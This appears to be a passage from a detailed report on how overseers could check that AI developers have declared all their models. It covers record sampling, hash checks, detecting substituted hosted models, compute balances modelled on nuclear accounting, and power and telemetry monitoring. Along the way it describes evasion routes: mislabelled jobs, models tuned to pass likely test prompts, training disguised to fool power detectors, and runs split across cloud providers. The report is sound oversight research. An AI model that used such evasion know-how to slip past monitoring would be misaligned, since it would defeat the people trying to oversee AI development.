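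According to McGraw Hill's textbook chapter *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, auditors also search the files of orders, delivery records and invoices that nobody has matched with each other. They write directly to suppliers too, including some the company says it owes little or nothing.

In *Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a teaching scenario from the US Defense Department's Inspector General, auditors ask an agency's managers why some invoices are missing from the books. The managers give no useful answer, but staff reveal that they were told to leave transactions out. The auditors then compare invoices, delivery documents and payments, and find that 85 of 120 transactions are unrecorded.

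A hidden model can leave similar traces after the date of a declaration, because the people who trained it will probably want to test it, copy it or give colleagues access. An overseer checking a declaration that covers the period up to 30 September should therefore look at October's records too. A large model that staff were testing on 5 October almost certainly existed by 30 September.

### From the declaration to the records

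Before asking for any records, the overseer should have the developer sign a final version of the declaration and treat any later change as a dated correction. Otherwise, the developer could wait to see what the overseer requests and then add the missing entries.

A hash can prove that nobody has altered the frozen version. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) recommends that auditors publish the hash of their conclusions in a public, timestamped place before they reveal the conclusions, because a log they date themselves is weaker evidence. A developer could also publish the hash of its declaration this way without making the contents public.

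The overseer should also ask the company to stop deleting relevant records. IAASA warns that some electronic information disappears after a set period, so an auditor may need to ask for it to be kept. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so a developer has an ordinary reason to delete old ones.

The most useful records are those that the company keeps for its own purposes.

| Record | Why the company keeps it | Possible trace of an undeclared model | What it could miss |
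|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | To share chips among teams | A long training job that produced no declared model | Jobs on machines outside the scheduler |
| Weight storage | To keep and back up checkpoints | A file large enough to be a complete model | Files that someone deleted or moved |
| Access permissions | To control who can open weights | A group of staff with rights to an unlisted model | Administrators who can open everything |
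| Internal model menus | To let staff choose a model | An unfamiliar name | Models visible to only a few people |
| Evaluation runs | To compare models | Test scores for an unlisted model | Models that nobody tested |
| Cloud bills | To pay for rented chips | Charges for an undeclared site | Chips that the company owns |
| Project budgets | To approve staff and computing | A funded project with no declared run | Spending under another project's name |

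Someone who hides a model by removing it from the internal menu may forget to remove its permissions, and the finance department will still have the cloud bill. When more departments keep records, that person has to deceive or recruit more people.

The overseer also needs to know that each record is complete. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces or the company's controls over it. For a job log, an overseer could watch an engineer extract the data, checking the search terms because a single filter can exclude a whole project. It could then pick some charges from the cloud bills and check that the matching jobs appear in the log. If the scheduler numbers jobs in sequence, any gaps also need an explanation.

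### How many jobs to check

A computer can compare every job in a log with the list of declared models in minutes. PCAOB gives automation as one reason to examine all items instead of a sample. But the comparison relies on labels, and someone could label a job for an undeclared model as work on a declared one. To find out what a job did, a person has to open its settings and identify the file it produced. This takes long enough that the overseer will probably have to check only a sample of jobs.

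Suppose that a log contains N jobs, d of which belong to an undeclared model, and the overseer examines n jobs at random. Each pick has a 1 − d/N chance of missing the undeclared model, so the chance of finding at least one of its jobs is approximately

1 − (1 − d/N)^n

If 20 of 2,000 large jobs belong to an undeclared model and the overseer checks 300, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The exact figure is about 96 per cent, because the overseer won't pick the same job twice. If only one job belongs to the undeclared model, the chance is 15 per cent, and the overseer would have to check 1,900 jobs to raise it to 95 per cent.

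These figures hold only if the overseer recognises every undeclared job it checks. If it detects only half of the false labels, its chance of catching the 20-job model falls to just under 80 per cent.

Sampling by computing use works better for large runs. If the single undeclared job used 1 per cent of all the chip-days in the log, an overseer who picks 300 chip-days at random and examines the job that used each one has a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But the same sample would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including an undeclared variant that used 500 of the 2.46 million chip-days that Larkfield, the invented developer, used for training in Ohio.

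Weight storage is a better place to look for small variants, because a checkpoint takes up about the same space however little computing went into it. There may also be few enough files to check them all. Larkfield declared 21 checkpoints. Suppose its storage system holds 24 files large enough to be complete models. Two of the extra files have the same hashes as declared checkpoints, so they are backups. The third matches nothing on the list. According to the access log, four people opened it in October, so the overseer can ask them about it.

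The overseer has to draw the sample, even if someone else examines the log. PCAOB's sampling rules require every item to have a chance of being selected, and a company that picks the sample can exclude some jobs from selection.

Most jobs that don't trace to a declared model will have an ordinary explanation, such as a crashed run, a test of new chips or work for a customer. The overseer should ask for the record that supports the explanation, for example the error report from the crash. If the record is missing, the safest course is to count the job as undeclared and see whether that would change the conclusion, as financial auditors do with missing documents. If three jobs in a random sample of 300 remain unexplained, the overseer should expect about 20 among all 2,000 jobs. This projection doesn't apply to jobs the overseer picked because they looked suspicious, since they aren't a random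 sample.

### Checking that the model shown is the model in use

A developer could list a model correctly and still give the overseer a different one to test, much as Theranos ran its proficiency tests on commercial machines instead of its own. An overseer with access to the files can calculate the hash of the weights it tested and compare it with the hash of the weights on the servers that staff use. If the hashes match, the weights are the same.

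A model name that appears in both the list and the company's records is weak evidence that both refer to the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a company can change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters behind a hosted model without changing its name. They collected 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers to identify the configuration. Over two months, none of the six model names they studied, including those of versions OpenAI had fixed to a particular date, referred to a configuration stable enough for an audit.

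A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same, so the overseer must also check which filters are on. Hashes can also differ for an innocent reason, since storing the weights in a less precise format to save memory changes the hash.

An overseer who can't examine the files on the servers can compare the models' answers instead. Most published tests of this kind are for customers who suspect that a service is secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one of the newest. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service, then runs the claimed model on its own computer to measure how predictable each answer is under that model, word by word. Honest services use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less predictable, so the test first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then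 counts the answers that are still very unpredictable and compares the count with a limit based on the settings honest services use.

On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. But in one combination, where the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, the test never caught it, and it caught it only 7 per cent of the time when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. An overseer looking for an undeclared checkpoint could have the same difficulty, because two checkpoints of one model may be at least as alike as two releases.

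Earlier tests did worse. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a test that compared outputs did no better than chance when a substitute wrote 20 per cent of the answers. TokenRhythm also ran its own adapted version of the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and found that it never detected a 10 per cent substitution under the same calibration. TokenRhythm has an interest in that result because it was comparing its own product with older ones. The earlier work is still right that the auditor's prompts should look like ordinary use, so that the service can't recognise them and send them to a different model. An overseer could send typical work requests from an ordinary staff account. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could also tune a changed model to give the expected answers to likely test prompts.

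The definition of "the same model" also matters. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a test for audits in which the provider takes part, including regulatory reviews, and defines a model's identity by its family and size. Larkfield's Heron and its helpful-only variant are the same model by that definition. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after authorised changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. Comparing answers is therefore a reasonable way to catch a crude swap, but a poor way to find a variant without safeguards unless the overseer also asks questions that only the safeguarded version should refuse.

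Access to a model's internal calculations may help auditors detect a developer that tampers with the model's answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that reports a model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked, and found that internal access helped detect this more than extra queries or computing did. The result is only suggestive because they used 1,500 small classifiers, which are far simpler than a frontier model. Outsiders sometimes have much less access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't have compared its answers with those of a declared model.

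### When the company keeps the records

The main weakness of all these checks is that the company keeps the records and could alter them. A small group hiding a model would have to change records held by several departments, and would probably miss some. But a company acting as a whole could run a secret project on separate machines with their own scheduler and storage, and withhold those machines' records from the overseer. The remaining records would match the declaration, so the overseer would need to compare the company's total computing capacity with its declared use.

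A tamper-evident log makes it harder to alter records unnoticed. In a simple version, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes a job from March, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. To hide the deletion, they would have to recalculate every later entry, which would change the most recent hash. If the company sends the latest hash to the overseer every day, the overseer can see that its copies no longer match the log. Sending the hashes reveals nothing about the jobs.

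A daily hash of the scheduler's log protects only what the log recorded. A job run on a machine outside the system leaves no entry, and a false label becomes as permanent as a true one. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure for their highest assurance level. A daily hash is much less ambitious, and a developer could probably start sending one soon, since programmers already use chains of hashes to track changes to software.

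A strong internal audit team would also help, because internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, and in principle they can see everything. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how such a team could examine logs, access controls and unreleased models. They found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covered controls across the whole organisation. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it doesn't require an internal audit department.

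An internal team also has more time than outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically get days rather than weeks, and that two had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Internal auditors could compare job logs with the model list every month and keep a record of which internal codename matches which declared name. An overseer could then repeat a sample of their checks, which is much quicker than starting from scratch.

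Outsiders may reasonably doubt that an in-house team can audit its own company impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. They would also bar auditors from checking controls they helped design, at least for a cooling-off period. Staff who built the job scheduler, for example, shouldn't certify its logs.

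Internal audit is most useful when a faction within the company has hidden a model from the board. If the directors approved the concealment, they can keep the auditors away from the project, and the auditors' clean report will make the declaration look more reliable than it is. An overseer should therefore ask the head of audit, without managers present, which systems the team has never been allowed to examine.

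## Reconciling computing capacity with declared use

Compute accounting starts from the chips instead of the company's records, so it can expose a secret project even if the developer has withheld the records of the machines running it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method. A data centre's operator adds up the computing used by the work it has declared and demonstrated, then compares the total with the chips' full capacity over the same period. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, the chips can't have carried one out.

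*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats reconciling computing capacity with declared use as a separate task from finding undeclared data centres. Reconciliation covers only the chips the overseer knows about.

### The balance

The overseer needs the two sides of this equation to agree:

chips × speed × utilisation × time = declared training + experiments + serving users + internal use + idle time + unexplained compute

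The left side is the amount of computation the chips could do. Speed is their peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve on real work. A developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, could perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 35 per cent utilisation.

The right side is what the developer did with its computing capacity. Idle time is counted as the work the idle chips would otherwise have done. Unexplained compute is what remains after the overseer subtracts the other terms, so it includes every error in those terms as well as any hidden run.

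The figures below are invented, but they split computing about equally between research and development (R&D) and running finished models, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports OpenAI did in 2025. The errors are standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically is from the true value.

| Term | Main evidence | Share of the year's chip time | Error in the term | Error added to the balance, in percentage points |
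|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The overseer's own chip count | 100% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Final training runs | Job logs, with parts of each run repeated | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Experiments | Job logs and the research teams' labels | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Serving users | Server logs, compared with sales | 40% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Internal use | Server logs | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Idle time | Job scheduler, compared with power use | 7% | 10% | 0.7 |
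| Unexplained compute | Whatever is left | 3% | | 4.7 in total |

If the errors are independent, the overseer combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined error is 4.7 points, and almost all of it comes from experiments and serving users, so counting the chips more carefully would barely reduce it.

The table uses chip time because utilisation is the least certain number in the equation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the long first phase of training. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. An overseer who picked a figure from these ranges could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

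A developer could also exploit uncertainty about utilisation. Suppose it says that its training and experiments ran at 20 per cent utilisation and took 45 per cent of the year's chip time. If they really ran at 25 per cent, they needed only 36 per cent, leaving 9 per cent for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job as an open research problem.

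Chip speed is less of a problem, but it depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers. Denain and Wu give Nvidia's H800 chip a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a standard format and 1.513 × 10^15 in a less precise one. An overseer who assumes the standard format would understate the chip's capacity by about a third if the developer used the other.

Declared training compute can also be ambiguous, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory and the declared figure may leave out the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration may be honest, but it leaves computation equal to half the declared run unaccounted for.

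An overseer can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing capacity with declared use in chip-days and converting only the unexplained part into FLOP, assuming the highest plausible utilisation. In the table, the unexplained 3 per cent is about 1.1 million chip-days, enough for a run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation or 4.7 × 10^25 at 50 per cent.

### The large share that goes to experiments

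Developers use most of their research computing for things other than the final runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 per cent if its Hailuo family of models is excluded.

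Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final training runs, and another $1.8 billion on serving users. The estimates rest partly on projections OpenAI had shown to investors, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as completely reliable. They also measure money instead of FLOP, and experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs because researchers wait between jobs, debug code and restart failed runs.

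The other $4.5 billion or so covers running trials at various scales, generating training data, doing basic research and training models the company never released. Overseers are looking for some of those unreleased models, and the developer can truthfully describe the work on them as R&D.

A run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would occupy the whole 100,000-chip cluster for 33 days, or 9 per cent of the year. That is nearly twice the chip time of all the final runs in the table, but less than a quarter of the chip time spent on experiments. A dishonest developer can therefore label the run as experiments, and its declared use will still match the cluster's capacity.

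The balance still helps, because the developer must now falsely label a very large number of chip-days. An overseer can then use the sampling method for job logs. If it picks 32 chip-days at random from the whole year and finds out what each one was for, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding the hidden run. If it recognises a false label only half the time, it needs about 65 chip-days for the same chance. Without a balance, the same sample would be much less useful, because the developer could have left the run out of the log.

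### What nuclear inspectors do with a discrepancy

Nuclear plants have kept balances of this kind for decades. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as the stock at the start of a period, plus additions, minus removals, minus the stock the operator measures at the end. The result should be zero for countable items such as sealed fuel rods, but it almost never is for powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error.

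An overseer can count a developer's chips one by one, like fuel rods, but has to measure its computing, like powder. It should therefore expect the chip count to match the declaration exactly and the compute balance to be off by a few per cent. Inspectors who doubt a figure for plutonium can often measure the material again, but nobody can go back and measure what a chip did, so the overseer needs records made at the time. That is a good reason to start collecting them before any dispute.

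When the balance doesn't close, the overseer must decide how large a gap deserves an investigation. Two kinds of mistake are possible. A false alarm is a gap that measurement error caused, and a missed detection is a real loss that measurement error concealed. With normally distributed errors, an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors goes off by chance 5 per cent of the time. To set it off 95 per cent of the time, the real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is therefore

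3.29 × standard error

The IAEA once used this formula to judge what its measurements could achieve, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

To detect a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the overseer divides 9 per cent by 3.29, so the standard error of a yearly balance has to be below about 2.8 per cent of the cluster's throughput, or roughly ten days of computing. The alarm would go off at any gap above 4.5 per cent, or 16 to 17 days.

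The invented balance isn't accurate enough. Its standard error is 4.7 per cent, so the alarm has to be set at 7.7 per cent, and the overseer would have only about a 62 per cent chance of catching the run. Halving the errors on experiments and on serving users would reduce the standard error to 2.6 per cent, which is just enough.

An error of 2.8 per cent is undemanding by nuclear standards. The IAEA expects errors of 0.2 per cent at uranium enrichment plants and 1 per cent at plutonium reprocessing plants. But it expects 25 per cent in separate waste stores, where the material is mixed and hard to measure, and a research cluster full of short, partly labelled experiments may be more like those stores.

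An overseer that accepts more false alarms can work with less precise measurements. If it accepted a false alarm in one yearly balance out of five, a standard error of 3.6 per cent would be enough to detect the run with 95 per cent probability. Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should also accept more false alarms, since the limits they use date from the 1970s. This seems sensible for AI, where a developer might spend a few days answering questions after a false alarm.

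By contrast, US federal regulations (eCFR) require certain nuclear research operations to investigate a difference only if it exceeds both a minimum weight and three standard errors. A balance with a 2.8 per cent error and that alarm level would almost never falsely flag an honest developer, but it would detect the hidden run only about 61 per cent of the time.

The formula has a worse consequence for large developers, because the smallest detectable loss grows with the size of the plant. Lyman reports an estimate for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of nuclear fuel a year. With a 1 per cent error, a yearly balance there could reliably detect only losses above 246 kilograms of plutonium, while inspectors aim to detect losses of 8 kilograms.

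Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 1.25 to 2.19 million, which is too wide for it to replace a count. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, so at 35 per cent utilisation that many chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. To detect the run by comparing a year's computing capacity with declared use, an overseer would need a standard error of about 0.16 per cent, which is lower than enrichment plants achieve when accounting for their uranium. With an error of 2.8 per cent, the overseer could reliably detect only runs above 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

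For the largest developers, comparing company-wide computing capacity with declared use can rule out a secret project on the scale of their next flagship model, but it can't be used to enforce the current legal thresholds.

### Yearly and monthly balances

Overseers could make a hidden run easier to detect by reconciling computing capacity with declared use more often, such as every month. Less computing is done in a month than over a longer period, so a hidden run that fits within the month is a larger share of the total. Whether this helps depends on how the developer spreads the run over time.

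In the table below, the yearly standard error is 2.8 per cent, the monthly errors are independent, and the overseer accepts a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. With twelve monthly tests, the threshold for each alarm has to be higher, at 2.63 standard errors, to stay within that 5 per cent.

| Hidden run on the 100,000-chip cluster | One yearly balance | Twelve monthly balances | Both, sharing the 5% |
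|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly over the year | 95% | 43% | At least 91% |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, all in one month | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The smaller run uses just over half the cluster for a month and stands out in that month's figures, but it is no bigger than the alarm level in the yearly balance. The larger run uses only 9 per cent of the chips at any time, which is less than one monthly standard error, so most months look normal.

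Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to nuclear accounting software, explains the general result, based on research by Avenhaus and Jaech. When a loss may be spread over the whole period in an unknown pattern, the most sensitive test is a single balance for that period. Splitting the period, or combining the monthly results in a cleverer way, can only lower the chance of detection. The same is true of splitting a plant into smaller areas, or a developer's fleet into sites. Frequent balances are better at detecting sudden losses and show roughly where and when a loss occurred.

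An overseer can test each month and also test the months added together, as the last column of the table assumes, though doing both makes the test slightly less sensitive to the slow run. Testing monthly also gives earlier warning. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a leak that eventually released about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant went unnoticed for eight months, according to Lyman, although the plant's operator had said it had near-real-time accounting.

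The monthly figures would be less reassuring if the same error recurred every month. A random error of 1 per cent a month shrinks to 0.3 per cent over a year, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the developer always overstates the computing needed to serve users by 1 per cent, the yearly figure will also be 1 per cent too high. The usual way to find such an error is to repeat part of the measurement with different equipment.

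### Telling training from other work

These statistical methods are based on the assumption that any errors in a developer's declarations are honest mistakes, so they don't work if the developer deliberately labels a training run as customer service. Researchers have therefore been looking for ways to tell from outside what a chip is doing.

The power use of a large training run rises and falls in a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Serving users produces no such regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

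Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect this rhythm using a single meter on a data centre's electricity supply. The rhythm drifts because one slow chip delays all the others, so they used a sonar method for tracking a tone whose frequency drifts. With two or more readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

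They then tried eight ways of hiding the run, and only one worked well. Varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

If that penalty held for a frontier model, the hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would grow from 9 per cent of the cluster's year to between 17 and 33 per cent, and a compute balance could detect it far more easily. A power meter and a compute balance would therefore work better together than either would alone.

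However, all of this evidence is simulated. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and they warn that other work with a similar cycle would trigger the detector. They compared a data centre mainly training one model with one mainly serving users. A frontier developer openly trains models all year, so a meter at its main sites would show only that training was under way. The method is most useful at sites where the developer says it does no large-scale training, such as those that run its chatbot.

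Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than the first phase of training. Denain and Wu describe it as inference-heavy, meaning that the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does for customers. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for synchronised training.

Tests on real hardware have been much smaller. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe measured the power of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, the researchers separated training from everything else with 97 per cent accuracy. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector prepared for disguises, but not for the specific one it was tested on, caught the training at least 99 per cent of the time for three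 of the four. Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Chips also report their own power use, memory use and activity, and collecting this data adds almost no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector built from more than 1,400 such records covering over 100 hours. These records included 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. Kimpson and colleagues describe a detector of this type that was 98.2 per cent accurate on ordinary jobs but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised ones. An operator could also falsify the readings, since it controls the machines that send them.

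*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers what an overseer can learn without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. The approach is to time small test calculations, which take longer on a chip that is busy with something else. This wouldn't identify the other work, but it could test a claim that chips were idle.

### Proof of training and chip logs

A developer can hide an undisclosed run by claiming that a declared model took more computing than it did. To check, an overseer can repeat parts of the declared run. The developer hands over the checkpoints, data and code. The overseer picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint from the start of each one, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating the steps also shows how much chip time the interval should have taken.

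If a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and fakes 100 of them, an overseer who repeats 30 intervals chosen at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. Repeating 30 intervals takes 3 per cent of the original run's compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is about ten days on 10,000 chips. Few outside assessors have that many chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can secure.

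Repeating the training is also inexact, because the same steps can give slightly different numbers on different machines. The overseer therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a developer might exploit with specially prepared code or data. Baker and colleagues list tests for such deception among the problems still to solve. There seems to be no public demonstration of the whole procedure on a frontier model.

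Chips could keep the necessary records themselves. Kimpson and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Shavit, and later work by O'Gara and colleagues, with proposing chips that log their activity for later analysis. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the idea to a whole data centre. Each job would produce a receipt that an overseer could verify without seeing the job's contents. If the receipts accounted for the data centre's full capacity and none came from a run above the threshold, they would prove that no such run took place there.

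This would remove most of the errors in the balance, but it requires secure chips. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip logging offers the greatest transparency of the methods they compare, but has unsolved technical problems and depends on suppliers the overseer may not trust. Developers might have to replace insecure chips. Alternatively, separate devices could intercept the data passing between existing chips and compare it with the declared work, though the strongest versions would also need redesigned hardware.

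*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave monitoring through chip hardware its lowest readiness rating, meaning that it lacks even working prototypes, and gave monitoring at the data-centre level its highest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more optimistic about compute accounting, rating its feasibility as medium and the time needed as less than a year.

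Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations of what a cheat would do. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, and most of this research concerns rival governments, which could tamper with hardware and silence witnesses. A regulator checking a company can demand its contracts, question its staff and fine it for a false answer. A rough balance of computing capacity against declared use might still help a regulator oversee an AI developer, even if it could never settle a dispute between two states.

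### What a balance misses

The most serious gap in this method is that it can miss small training runs. Larkfield, the invented developer, trained its variant without safeguards using 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the 100,000-chip cluster about 21 hours. To detect that run by comparing a year's computing capacity with declared use, an overseer would need a standard error of 0.07 per cent. The power-meter test wouldn't help either, because Kimpson and colleagues treat small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background activity in every data centre.

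A developer can have an undisclosed model without a new training run if it obtains weights from a partner or keeps a checkpoint it said it had deleted. Either takes hardly any computing. Staff who then use the model do consume computing, but in the reconciliation this looks like any other internal use. An overseer is more likely to find the copy by searching the company's storage.

As training methods improve, an overseer has to detect smaller training runs. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that GPT-5 took less training computing than GPT-4.5, and Denain and Wu note that a company that knows which ideas worked elsewhere can skip much of the experimentation. If a new method allowed a developer to match a 10^26 FLOP model with a fifth of the computing, the overseer's standard error would have to fall from 2.8 to about 0.6 per cent to keep the same chance of detecting the run. An overseer therefore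 has to improve its measurements over time to keep finding models of the same ability.

A developer might also divide a run between several data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency. Comparing capacity with declared use across the whole company would still cover the run if the overseer has counted every site. The overseer can't fully reconcile the two if the developer withholds some of its capacity as classified.

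## Checking declarations against chip, cloud, power and satellite records

To find a computing site that a developer left out of its compute balance, an overseer needs records from the people who sold the chips, rented them out, supplied their electricity or photographed the building.

Harack and colleagues think that governments can observe the broad shape of each other's computing and power investments from outside, but can't reliably tell what computations are being run. A regulator checking a company has the same difficulty, though it may be able to demand documents from the company's suppliers.

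### Chip sales and shipments

A handful of manufacturers hold the sales records for most AI chips. Epoch AI's sales data covers the five largest, and Epoch believes that adding smaller ones, such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, would not meaningfully change its analysis. A regulator with the power to question those five companies could therefore trace most of the supply. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but warn that it will get harder the longer governments wait. Chips that securely report their own location are much further from being available.

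A manufacturer knows who bought its chips, but the buyer may be a server maker or a cloud company that passes them on. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and use, so a shipment in September is weak evidence of what a developer was running that month.

Overseers without legal powers have to rely on public estimates, such as Epoch AI's for OpenAI, which are too imprecise to reveal anything but an enormous omission.

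Purchase records for chips don't show where the chips are now. In its *Methodology* for tracking data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that the database leaves out, because it favours large American sites and doesn't try to list everything.

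### Cloud contracts and investor filings

The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. An overseer who looked only for Anthropic's own buildings would miss the site, and one who credited it to SpaceXAI would count the chips under the wrong developer. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding software company Cursor share the newer Colossus 2.

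A chip rental contract shows who may use the chips and for how long, and both the provider and the developer have a copy. An overseer should ask the provider for its copy and the matching invoices, because a developer may not use the capacity it books. Without a legal right to ask, the overseer may learn nothing, since these arrangements are often secret.

Some details reach the public through documents for investors. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator that described an expansion of at least 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 400 megawatts (MW) of computing power. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that the company also told investors about possible fines of up to $6.1 million two weeks before the state regulator released the details.

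These filings are more trustworthy than a press release because a company that misleads its investors risks lawsuits and penalties. But they cover what matters to investors, so they might omit a site that costs little compared with the company's total spending. Developers that have never sold shares or bonds to the public may file nothing.

An overseer also needs to know who is behind a cloud account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump took office a year later and doesn't seem to have done so since.

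That rule would have been little help in finding an American developer's hidden models, because it was aimed at foreigners renting American machines. A more useful rule would cover domestic customers and make providers record each customer's parent company, the number of chips rented and the dates. It would also have to require reports from different providers to be combined. At 35 per cent utilisation, a developer needs about 37,000 of the chips described earlier to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If it rented 7,500 from each of five providers, no single provider would be supplying enough chips to finish the run in that time.

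### Grid connections and permits

Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses, but they usually treat it as confidential, so an overseer needs the customer's consent or a legal order. Public figures mostly give the size of the connection. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, announced around the start of December 2026 that it had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Elon Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt (1,000 MW), but the utility didn't confirm the figure or how much power was available immediately (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

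Permit records are easier to get, because American local governments often publish them online. Data centres normally need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that it can be much lower, increasingly so at the largest sites.

A permit application can reveal a site before it is built. SpaceX applied to Texas's environmental regulator on 13 November 2026 for permission to install about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells, and journalists had found the application by the end of the month. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Plans 4.3GW Texas AI Data Centre Powered by Bloom Fuel Cells* reports that the site would train an AI model for a planned network of satellites. Few permits disclose what the computing is for. The regulator has not yet ruled on the application,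 so the site may never be built.

Searching permits won't reveal equipment that a company installed without one.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

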